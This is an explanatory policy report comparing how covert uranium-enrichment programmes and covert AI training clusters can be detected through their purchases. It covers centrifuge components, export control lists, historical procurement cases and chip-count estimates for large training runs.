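# Centrifuge Components and AI Chips as Targets of Supply-Chain Detection

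## What a covert programme has to buy, and how purchases reveal it

Supply-chain detection means inferring that a hidden programme exists from attempts to buy, ship or make the goods it needs. Governments have long used it against secret uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) reports that roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them relied heavily on foreign supplies. Researchers who draft international limits on AI development now propose to watch the trade in AI chips for much the same reason. A state that wants to train a powerful AI system in secret needs hardware that very few companies can make.

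### What a centrifuge plant does and needs

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These are isotopes, variants of the same element with slightly different weights. Most reactors run on uranium-235. Commercial fuel needs 3 to 5% uranium-235, while *How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, puts the requirement for a weapon at 80 to 95%. Because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, a plant has to separate them by weight.

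The usual tool for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge. A chemical plant first combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at a moderate temperature. The gas then enters the centrifuge's rotor, a spinning tube that pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall while the lighter ones gather nearer the centre. This produces two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect many in a cascade. They run groups of centrifuges side by side to handle enough gas, and pass the richer stream from group to group until it reaches the concentration they want. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that the same machines can serve a reactor or a bomb, and only the piping between them has to change.

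Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by how many it delivers in a year. An operator with plenty of natural uranium can make the same product with fewer SWU by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Albright and colleagues estimate that 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, takes about 5,000 SWU. At 1 SWU per machine per year, their round figure for Iran's IR-1 model, a plant would need 5,000 centrifuges to make that much in a year. Fuel for one large power reactor can take ten times as much work, so a plant built for bombs can be much smaller than an ordinary civil one.

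A state that sets out to build such a plant needs three groups of goods:

- Rotor parts and materials. These include maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel that aerospace firms and toolmakers also use), high-strength aluminium, carbon fibre, bearings and ring magnets.
- Machines that make the parts, such as flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, filament-winding machines for carbon fibre, and computer-controlled machine tools.
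- Plant equipment: vacuum pumps, valves, pressure gauges, and the frequency converters that supply the centrifuge motors with current at the right frequency.

Few developing countries can make all of this to the necessary standard. Albright and colleagues found that even states that could make an item themselves have often bought it abroad, because buying was cheaper and quicker and the goods were more reliable. Industrial skill alone therefore does not rule out foreign purchases that could be detected.

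The best-known illicit supplier was the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who built a buying operation for Pakistan's own centrifuges and then used it to sell enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, the network agreed to supply Libya with a whole plant of 10,000 centrifuges, or about 1 million parts, before the seizure of a shipment in an Italian port in 2003 helped bring the network down.

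Exporting governments coordinate their controls on these goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps two lists. The "trigger list" covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The dual-use list covers items that can make a major contribution to a weapons effort but also have non-nuclear uses, for example in industry. Investigators also use watch lists, which are short lists of goods whose purchase, especially in combination, points to a particular kind of programme. A watch list can include goods that no government controls, because secret programmes have repeatedly sought them.

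### Where AI computing comes from

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common kind. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides AI chip production into design, fabrication and packaging.

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and a leading chip takes a year or longer to design. Most of these companies send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds up the circuits on discs of silicon in hundreds of steps. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei is the main exception because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

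To work at full speed, the processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. TSMC packages the processor and memory into one unit. Server makers then build these units into machines for data-centre racks. The final user may own those machines, or may rent time on them from a cloud company without ever taking delivery of a chip.

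Chip factories depend on the companies that make chipmaking tools. The most demanding tool is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes it, and a single machine can weigh 165 tons.

An unexplained order for high-bandwidth memory is much stronger evidence of AI chip production than an unexplained order for advanced processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The rest of those processors went into other products.

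Chips differ so much in computing power that their number alone is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would supply the same computing capacity. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts about 147,600 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, sold in early 2022, as about 46,600 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of an H100 each. It counts the roughly 800,000 Google chips that the supplier Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents, or two and a half each. Like the SWU for centrifuges, the unit converts a number of machines into an amount of capacity.

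A centrifuge programme mostly buys parts, materials and tools, and then has to build the machines and learn to run them. Iran began its centrifuge effort in 1985 and did not have its first plant until the early 2000s, so outsiders had more than fifteen years to notice what it was buying. A state that buys AI accelerators, by contrast, gets the finished machine. It still needs servers, buildings, electricity and skilled staff, but it makes fewer purchases that could reveal the programme, and it can start using the chips soon after delivery.

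### How buying leaves traces

A nuclear purchase usually begins with the programme's engineers listing what they need. A state procurement organisation takes over the list, and front companies and foreign brokers approach the suppliers. The earliest visible sign is an enquiry, typically an e-mail or fax asking for a price, which names a company, an item, a quantity and sometimes a supposed end-user. A weapons programme may need thousands of items but will probably use far fewer trading companies, so the same names tend to appear in the files of different manufacturers. Albright and colleagues regard enquiries as especially useful because suppliers receive them before any goods have moved.

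If an item is on a control list, the exporter has to apply for a licence, which lets officials see the buyer and the declared use. In Britain, for example, the export control office and a specialist non-proliferation unit jointly assess applications for trigger-list goods. For AI chips, US rules also require exporters to trace the end-users, although the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, describes continuing gaps in enforcement.

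Payments also leave records, because few suppliers accept cash and a smuggler normally has to move money through banks, which report suspicious transfers to the authorities. Shipping the goods creates customs records, which are good enough for Epoch AI to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. In September 2026 C4ADS combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company data. Without inspecting any data centres, it identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

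None of these records is complete, and smugglers know where the gaps are. A front company in the supplier's own country can make an export look like a domestic sale, which needs no licence. Brokers route goods through countries with weak controls, so each document describes only one leg of the journey. If a state makes an item itself, there is no foreign order to detect.

### Detecting a purchase, stopping it, and verifying an agreement

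Noticing a purchase does not alone prevent it. In 2002 and 2003 a European maker of vacuum equipment received enquiries for valves from trading companies in Iran, Italy, South Korea and elsewhere. Its staff suspected that Iran's enrichment programme was behind them, refused to respond, and passed the enquiries to the authorities. Officials took more than a year to agree that the valves could be for centrifuges and to alert other companies and governments. In the meantime Iran bought the valves from less careful suppliers. Interdiction, which means stopping the goods by refusing a sale, denying a licence or seizing a shipment, had failed, but detection succeeded because the enquiries gave independent support for the view that Iran was scaling up its centrifuge programme.

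*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. One intercepted order can show that something is wrong, but a year without any is weak evidence of compliance unless the observer also knows what share of illicit orders is normally detected.

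That is one reason nuclear agreements do not rely on trade data alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system in which states declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and international inspectors check those declarations on site. To find secret facilities, the inspectors depend largely on tips from national intelligence agencies, along with their own more limited information.

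The distinction also affects how to read the evidence on chips. Today's controls on chip sales to China are export laws of the United States and some of its allies. China never agreed to them, so smuggling chips there breaks those laws but no treaty. Smuggling cases can show how well governments detect and stop purchases, but not how a regime would perform if the buyer's own government had accepted declarations and inspections.

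### What an AI agreement might limit

Proposals for an AI agreement differ, but most of them rely on controlling computing hardware. Baker imagines a rule that would require an independent safety auditor to approve any high-risk training run in advance, with the amount of computation as one possible test of risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes thresholds on total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs), from thresholds on speed, measured in FLOP per second. A modest group of chips can exceed a limit on total computation if it runs for long enough, while a limit on speed applies to the chips' capacity, whatever their owner is doing with them. Some proposals would also cap the production of new chips.

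A party could break such an agreement by running a forbidden training job in a declared data centre. Purchase records would be of little help in detecting this, so inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing. The party could also keep a covert cluster, a group of AI chips hidden from the other parties and large enough to matter under the agreement. This is closer to a secret enrichment plant, and supply-chain detection is most useful here.

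Scher and Thiergart think chips are a more reliable target for detection than data centres, even though a large data centre is a big building with a heavy demand for power. One reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow. Another is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so that sites with 5,000 chips each, for example, might together carry out a run that none could manage alone. The draft treaty text and commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rely partly on purchase records, on the grounds that even a classified government project will probably have got its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for a state that buys its chips on the world market, but much less so for one that can make its own.

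### Five properties that affect detection

How much a purchase reveals depends on the good. Five properties matter most in comparing centrifuge goods with AI chips.

| Property | Meaning | Why it affects detection |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | How closely the good fits one particular use | The fewer other uses a good has, the fewer innocent explanations a buyer can offer. |
| Volume | How many items a programme needs | Large or repeated orders give suppliers and governments more chances to notice. |
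| Supplier concentration | How few companies can make the good | A government can get records from three manufacturers far more easily than from three hundred. |
| Civil demand | How much lawful trade in the good exists | Illicit orders hide more easily among many similar lawful ones. |
| Traceability | How well an observer can follow an item after its sale | A sales record loses much of its value if nobody can say where the item is now. |

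How specific a good is to one use and how much civil demand it has are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. AI accelerators are highly specific, since hardly anyone buys them except to do AI work, but the lawful demand for AI work is enormous. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. An order for accelerators therefore leaves little doubt that the buyer plans to do AI work, but it barely helps to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one.

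## What an item shows about its intended use

A customs officer who finds a centrifuge rotor can be fairly sure what it is for. The officer learns much less from a vacuum pump, because food packers, chipmakers and universities buy them too. Other centrifuge goods range between these two extremes, and governments have designed their export controls around these differences.

### Centrifuge goods, from rotors to pumps

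Finished rotors and bellows reveal the most about their intended use because both have to be light and very strong, and almost nobody outside uranium enrichment needs them in that form. Bellows join the sections of a long rotor, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* explains that they let the assembly flex when it spins at higher speeds.

The materials and machines used to make rotors are weaker evidence of intended use. Aubert & Duval's *MY19*, a manufacturer's data sheet for one maraging steel, lists structural parts, rocket motor bodies for missiles, and centrifuge components as the steel's applications. An unexplained order for this steel could therefore come from a centrifuge maker, a missile maker, or a buyer with an innocent use. Flow-forming machines are similarly ambiguous because aerospace firms also use them to make thin-walled tubes.

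Vacuum pumps, valves and pressure gauges show the least about their intended use, because ordinary chemical plants are full of them. The computerised control equipment that North Korea bought for its centrifuges is also used in petrochemical plants, according to Albright and colleagues. Such ordinary uses make a cover story easy to find, and front companies have often told suppliers that such goods were going to Iran's petrochemical or car industry.

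The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two control lists broadly follow this ranking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, publishes both as INFCIRC/254, with the trigger list in Part 1 and the dual-use list in Part 2.

| Goods | Uses outside enrichment | Usual place on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Finished rotors, bellows and other purpose-made centrifuge parts | Almost none | Part 1 |
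| Maraging steel, high-strength aluminium, carbon fibre, flow-forming and filament-winding machines | Some, mainly in aerospace, missiles and tooling | Part 2, if they meet set specifications |
| Vacuum pumps, valves, pressure gauges, frequency converters | Very many | Part 2 if they meet set specifications, Part 1 if built especially for nuclear use, otherwise neither |

The last row shows that a good's name does not determine whether it is controlled. Between 2007 and 2011, Iran sought 1,767 valves from Germany for a reactor at Arak. Albright and colleagues report that most were not on any control list. But a large share of one group were specially designed for nuclear use, and German law explicitly controlled those.

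### How the lists define an item

Part 1 gets its nickname because exporting one of its items triggers a demand for safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting in the receiving country. Part 2 requires more judgement. Under its guidelines, as published in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006), governments should consider whether the good suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. Before approving a sale, they should also obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and an assurance that it will not go into nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear plants.

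Since most Part 2 goods have a civil market, the list usually defines them by measurable specifications. For example, it covers a frequency converter only if the converter has a certain kind of electrical output and keeps its frequency stable to better than 0.2%. Albright and colleagues found an Iranian firm advertising converters in English, apparently for export. The advertised output met the first condition, but the advertisement did not give the frequency stability, so it did not show whether the converter was a listed item.

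Governments negotiate these figures and have to leave room for normal commerce. The lists also change slowly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group generally revises them once a year and sends the combined changes to the IAEA for official publication every three years. The latest official versions are dated 21 April 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Albright and colleagues complain that some goods were listed only after secret programmes had spent years buying them in large quantities.

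A "catch-all" rule requires a licence even for an unlisted good if the good is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive programme. But somebody has to suspect that purpose first, and a company selling ordinary valves seldom has the information to do so. Albright and colleagues consider the rule very hard to apply without help from the government.

### Unfinished parts and goods just under the limit

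A precise definition helps honest exporters, but smugglers can also use it to find ways around the controls, such as buying a part before it is finished. From 1988 to 1993, Ernest Piffl, who ran a small company near Stuttgart, exported thousands of unfinished scoops to Pakistan. Scoops draw gas out of a centrifuge rotor, but the unfinished ones looked like thin metal pipes. Piffl called them "preformed parts for writing instruments" and argued in court that the German control list covered only finished components.

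The court disagreed, according to *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl* in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Turning the pipes into scoops took only a few fairly easy steps, and the German list covered special parts that fit only a listed product. The price also made the cover story less plausible, since each piece cost about 20 marks, far more than a blank for a pen. In 1998 Piffl received a prison sentence of three and a half years.

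That ruling was firmer than the international guidelines. The 2006 edition says that sales of component parts should not defeat the controls, but it leaves each government to do what it can and notes that suppliers were still looking for a workable definition of a component.

Buyers can also ask for something slightly worse than the listed item. The pressure gauges that Pakistan and Iran most wanted came from the American company MKS, and export controls covered them because they contained corrosion-resistant metals. Iran also sought other makers' gauges, which lacked those metals and were less tightly controlled. Albright and colleagues judge that these gauges worked adequately in Iran's centrifuge plants. Over one year spanning 2008 and 2009, Iranian agents sent German manufacturers more than 40 enquiries for such gauges. The German government tracked the enquiries and worked with the manufacturers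 to prevent any sales. But in 2009, a Chinese company acting for an Iranian client obtained 108 European-made gauges through a distributor in Taiwan.

An order just under a limit deserves more attention than its legal status suggests, especially if the buyer's stated purpose does not explain the choice.

### The ring-magnet enquiry

The best-known dispute over a below-limit good began in late 2011, when the Iranian trading company Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars used a commercial Chinese website to ask for 100,000 ring magnets. A centrifuge needs such magnets in the bearing that steadies the top of its rotor. Albright published the enquiry in February 2013 and reported that the dimensions matched those of the magnets in Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. At two per machine, the magnets would have been enough for 50,000 centrifuges. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets*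 (2013) put that at more than five times the number Iran then had. The quantity also matched Iran's known plans, since its engineers had designed the main plant at Natanz to hold 50,000 IR-1s.

The Washington Post described the magnets as "highly specialized". The physicist Yousaf Butt objected in LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt* that they were common. He lists loudspeakers, electric motors, car radiator fans and field telephones among their uses, but accepts that magnets of this strength could also suit an IR-1. The newspaper's ombudsman also had doubts about the reporting, writing in a letter reprinted in *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (Butt, 2014) that the Iranian company certainly seemed to be looking for magnets, but that the documents did not support the phrase "place the order". There was also no evidence that a sale had gone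 through.

Critics also pointed out that the magnets had less than a third of the strength at which the suppliers' controls begin. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013), in *Ring Magnets*, tested this objection against an older case. In 1991 Pakistan had tried to buy ring magnets in Germany for its P2 centrifuge, which was more advanced than the IR-1, and those magnets were slightly weaker than those in the Iranian enquiry. A magnet can therefore be too weak for the control list and still strong enough for an old centrifuge design. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis concluded that the strength was consistent with an IR-1, though other uses remained possible. They also wanted to see the dimensions, which were the closest match in the case, but outsiders could not check them because Albright had withheld them as sensitive.

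The buyer's identity adds considerable evidence about the intended use. Canada had sanctioned the company in December 2012 for contributing to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities, and the United States followed in August 2014. According to Iran Watch's *Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars*, the company also tried between 2010 and 2013 to buy high-strength carbon fibre suitable for advanced centrifuge rotors and missile parts. A loudspeaker factory has no obvious need for such fibre. The magnets alone would have been weak evidence, but together with the quantity, the reported dimensions and the buyer's other attempted purchases, they make a centrifuge purpose the more likely explanation. Investigators use watch lists to look for such combinations.

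### Iraq's aluminium tubes

A decade earlier, a similar argument from dimensions and materials had led to a badly wrong conclusion. In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and part of the order was stopped in Jordan. The dual-use list covered tubes of that alloy and diameter, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose.

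CIA analysts argued that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. They cited the strong alloy, tight tolerances, high price and secrecy of the purchase, and doubted that anyone would pay for such precision in an artillery rocket. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the walls were much too thick for an efficient rotor, and noted that the tubes had the same dimensions as those Iraq had already used to make 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the specialists. Albright, who later publicised the magnet enquiry, also publicly questioned the CIA's case.

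The CIA's view prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies that also included the dissent. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the CIA's view to the UN Security Council in February 2003. On 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

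The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that rocket production best explained the tubes. It found no sign that Iraq had restarted its centrifuge programme. Iraqi engineers had set the puzzling tolerances because they were trying to fix a rocket that flew inaccurately. The US Senate's intelligence committee also concluded that year that the available intelligence had pointed to rockets.

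Whether an item is on a control list determines who needs a licence, but it is poor evidence of what a particular buyer intends. Iraq's tubes met a controlled specification but had nothing to do with enrichment, while the magnets Iran sought probably were connected to enrichment even though they fell far below a controlled specification.

The two cases differ most in how well the goods fitted their possible uses. The magnets reportedly matched a centrifuge that Iran was already running in the thousands. The tubes exactly fitted a rocket that Iraq was known to make, but were poorly suited to any centrifuge. The CIA had spent too much effort on whether the tubes could serve as rotors, which was possible with enough reworking, and too little on whether Iraq was more likely to have ordered them for rotors than for rockets.

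### AI chips and performance thresholds

Nobody is likely to dispute what a rack of Nvidia H100s is for. The manufacturer prints a model number on the product and publishes its performance, and a data-centre accelerator has no plausible use in a rocket or a loudspeaker. Gaming cards are the main ambiguous case, because the most powerful ones can also run AI software.

The same AI chip can be used to train a model that breaks an international limit, answer customers' questions or help design proteins. An operator can switch it between these uses within minutes, without physically changing it.

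US export rules deal with the problem by ignoring use at first and asking how powerful the chip is. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on, and if a chip handles several sizes, the rule uses the one that gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure, from Nvidia, already counts multiplications and additions separately, so multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

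A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Commerce Department added it in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips. A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Control tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
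| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The lower tier applies only to chips that their makers design or market for data centres.

Chip designers have designed chips around these thresholds from the beginning. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing performance with a chip-to-chip link of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second but kept nearly all of the processing power that matters for AI. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed criterion and covered both chips.

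Nvidia then produced the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. On paper it has around 15% of an H100's processing power. But its memory, which the thresholds did not measure, is larger than the standard H100's and moves data faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text with a finished model, so the H20 lost much less of its value for running AI systems than for training them.

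In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and that summer it agreed to grant such licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and opened case-by-case review for China-bound chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That range includes Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The January rule changed only how officials treat applications, not the thresholds in the table. These limits therefore reflect what the US government is willing to let companies sell at a given time and are a poor guide to which chips could matter under an international agreement.

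Nvidia's approach resembles Iran's search for pressure gauges that just escaped control, since both were guided by a published threshold. But Iran's agents had to find suitable goods in an existing market and hide their intended use, while Nvidia designed new products to fit the rule and sold them openly and lawfully. Buyers can also make up for a limit on each chip by buying more chips. By TPP, about seven H20s equal one H100, so a large enough order of permitted chips can provide as much processing power as a smaller order of restricted ones, although connecting them is harder and uses more electricity. An agreement that counted H100-equivalents would have to include the H20s.

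### Knowing what a thing is and knowing what it is for

An item's specificity depends on how clearly it shows what it is and what its owner will do with it. A vacuum pump shows little about either. An AI accelerator is very easy to identify but shows little about how it will be used.

Centrifuge rotors, like AI chips, have lawful uses. But few organisations enrich uranium lawfully, and governments and inspectors generally know who they are. If a rotor turns up anywhere else, its location is most of the evidence that it is meant for unlawful use. AI chips have thousands of lawful owners, and current law doesn't require most of them to tell any inspector what they have.

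An AI agreement could narrow that gap by requiring owners to declare every chip above a certain performance level. Having an undeclared chip above that level would then be a violation, whatever software it was running. The declarations would not show how the declared chips were being used.

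## How many centrifuges or chips a covert programme needs

A covert programme needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges or AI chips, and it must buy, ship and hide each one. A single undeclared centrifuge or chip might violate an agreement, but it would be almost useless to the programme. For either technology, the number needed is the total work divided by the work one machine does in the time available.

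### Centrifuges for one weapon a year

Albright and colleagues base their estimate of 5,000 SWU for one weapon on a round figure of 200 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. For a programme that wants enough for one weapon every year:

centrifuges needed = 5,000 ÷ output of one centrifuge in SWU per year

The table gives their results for five levels of output, with the matching numbers of two components.

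| Output per centrifuge (SWU per year) | Centrifuges | Bottom bearings | Fast-acting valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

Each machine has one bottom bearing. In the designs that Pakistan and Iran used, each machine also has three fast-acting valves, which let a control system cut off its gas and help protect the centrifuges from crashing. A cascade can easily have 25 other valves, which the table leaves out. A programme with weak machines needs more cascades, and so more of these valves.

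Actual centrifuges cover most of this range. A Soviet machine of the 1950s delivered about 0.6 SWU a year, so a plant for one weapon a year would have needed more than 8,000 of them. Iran's IR-1 delivers 1.3 or 1.4 SWU when it runs alone but less in a cascade, so 1 SWU is a reasonable round figure. Pakistan's P2 delivers about 5 SWU, so roughly 1,000 would be enough. The Khan network's deal with Libya was for 10,000 centrifuges of this type, which in theory could have produced material for ten weapons a year. Each machine in that deal had about 100 parts, so even a plant of 1,000 centrifuges would need about 100,000 parts.

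### Fewer machines, harder purchases

A state that moves from 1-SWU to 5-SWU machines needs only a fifth as many bearings and valves, but some other items become harder to buy. A better centrifuge can be the same size as a worse one, but its rotor spins faster and so needs stronger material. In the survey of centrifuge types by Albright and colleagues, every machine with an aluminium rotor delivered 2 SWU a year or less. Where the material is known, the machines that reached 5 SWU used maraging steel or carbon fibre.

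The choice of machine therefore affects what outsiders can notice. A plant that uses weak centrifuges needs many of them, so it places many orders for pumps, valves and gauges, most of which look ordinary individually. Iran's ring-magnet enquiry was large because the IR-1 was weak. Using fewer, stronger machines reduces the number of orders, but some of those orders are for materials that already interest investigators.

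Albright and colleagues argue that a developing country could not avoid illicit purchases by building simple, low-output centrifuges, an idea they attribute to the analyst Scott Kemp. They say that even these machines need precisely made rotating parts and strong materials, and that a plant that uses them needs far more vacuum pumps, valves and measuring equipment than a plant with better machines.

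Their survey gives them some support, since every developing country in it bought goods abroad. But it could include only programmes that outsiders had discovered, and a state that bought nothing abroad would have been the hardest to discover. They expected most new programmes to aim for 2 to 5 SWU per machine, partly so that the programmes would have less to buy.

A programme also has to buy more than the finished plant contains, because it spoils some of what it makes. Iraqi workers left windows open and let sand blow into the machines that would form their rotors. Iraq's designers demanded more precision than the parts needed, which increased the number of rejects. In Iran, technicians handled centrifuge parts with bare hands, leaving corrosive residues, and made simple assembly mistakes.

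Purchases continue after the plant starts running, because centrifuges and the equipment around them wear out or break. If a tenth of the machines in a 5,000-centrifuge plant failed each year, the operator would need parts for 500 new ones to keep output steady. North Korea's known purchases in the 2000s included spare parts for centrifuge-related equipment. An observer who missed the original orders may therefore still notice the programme years later.

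### Chips for one large training run

The equivalent calculation for AI starts with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

chips needed = training computation ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves during the run. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

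A run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs above that size. The estimate assumes that each H100 has a 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, so it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. Major AI labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so about 14,500 chips would be enough if utilisation stayed the same. An agreement that limited operations without specifying the number format would leave a factor of two open to dispute.

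Newer chips reduce the count further, and older or deliberately weakened ones raise it. The table repeats the calculation using conversion rates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's April 2026 analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It also shows a run ten times as large.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips for 10^26 operations | Chips for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 193,000 | 1.9 million |
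| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 29,000 | 289,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 12,600 | 126,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 11,600 | 116,000 |

These figures are based on every chip reaching the same share of its advertised speed, which may overstate the performance of some. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether Chinese chips perform as specified. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are newer than any in the table, brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A chip five times as fast as an H100 would reduce the number needed for 10^26 operations to below 6,000.

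A programme that uses better centrifuges has to master stronger materials, but one that buys better chips faces no such trade-off. Newer chips also cost less for the work they do. Epoch AI estimates in its sales methodology that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, while a B200 in Nvidia's rack systems cost $33,000 to $42,000 and did two and a half times as much work. The main obstacle to buying newer chips is US export law.

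Nvidia mostly sells its B200s in racks of 72, so 11,600 of them would fill about 160 racks. Epoch AI collected price estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack, so the whole order would cost roughly $420 million to $560 million. That is a lot of money for a smuggler to move, but it is less than half of one percent of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. The order would also contain far fewer items than the 100,000 parts in a modest centrifuge plant.

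A project that has to develop its own methods needs more computing than the final run requires. Most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Failed and exploratory runs are the AI counterpart of Iraq's rejected parts. A project that followed a published or stolen recipe could skip many of them.

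Spares are a smaller problem for a chip buyer than for a centrifuge operator. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of a chip at three to six years, far longer than a 100-day run. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips. Even so, a covert cluster could do its work after one round of purchases, and an observer who missed those purchases might have no later ones to detect.

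### How large the biggest runs could be

Developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train their largest models, but the size of their data centres roughly limits how much they could have used. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in June 2025 had a capacity of 300,000 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions as before, it could have completed a training run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. The capacity of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. If that growth continued, it would have passed 1.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2026, enough for about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

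A company's total computing gives a looser limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the other four leading developers between 0.6 and 1.6 million each. OpenAI's whole stock could have performed about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Its training runs presumably used well under that number, since about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users and much of the rest to experiments.

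By these figures, a large declared site could also easily break a 10^26 limit without buying more chips. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it could finish in about two days the run that takes 29,000 H100s 100 days.

### A small share of a growing stock

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Perhaps only 16 million were running by then, because buyers need time to install new chips. The 29,000 H100s in the example are about 0.14% of the 20 million sold.

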